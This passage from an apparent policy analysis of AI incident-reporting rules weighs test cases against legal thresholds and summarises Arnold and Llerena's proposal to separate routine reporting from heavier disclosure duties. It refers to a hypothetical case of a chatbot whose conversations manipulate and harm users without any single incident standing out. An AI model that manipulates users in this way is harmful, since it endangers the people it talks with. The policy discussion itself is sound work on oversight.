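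These results depend partly on the choice of cases. The drafters of most lists already feared cyberattacks, so the attack was an easy test for those lists. The manipulation case is hypothetical and was written so that no single incident causes the harm. It cannot show how often such harms will occur, but it does show that a law can fail to cover a death toll far above its own threshold.

Arnold and Llerena propose to separate reporting from heavier duties. Developers would report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, while more onerous disclosures would be limited to narrow categories. An agency would adjust the reporting rules as it learned which events matter. Such a rule could have brought the message board to officials' attention in May, when no one had been harmed. It would have helped less with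 the chatbot, because the developer would have had nothing unexpected to report until somebody measured how the conversations were affecting users.
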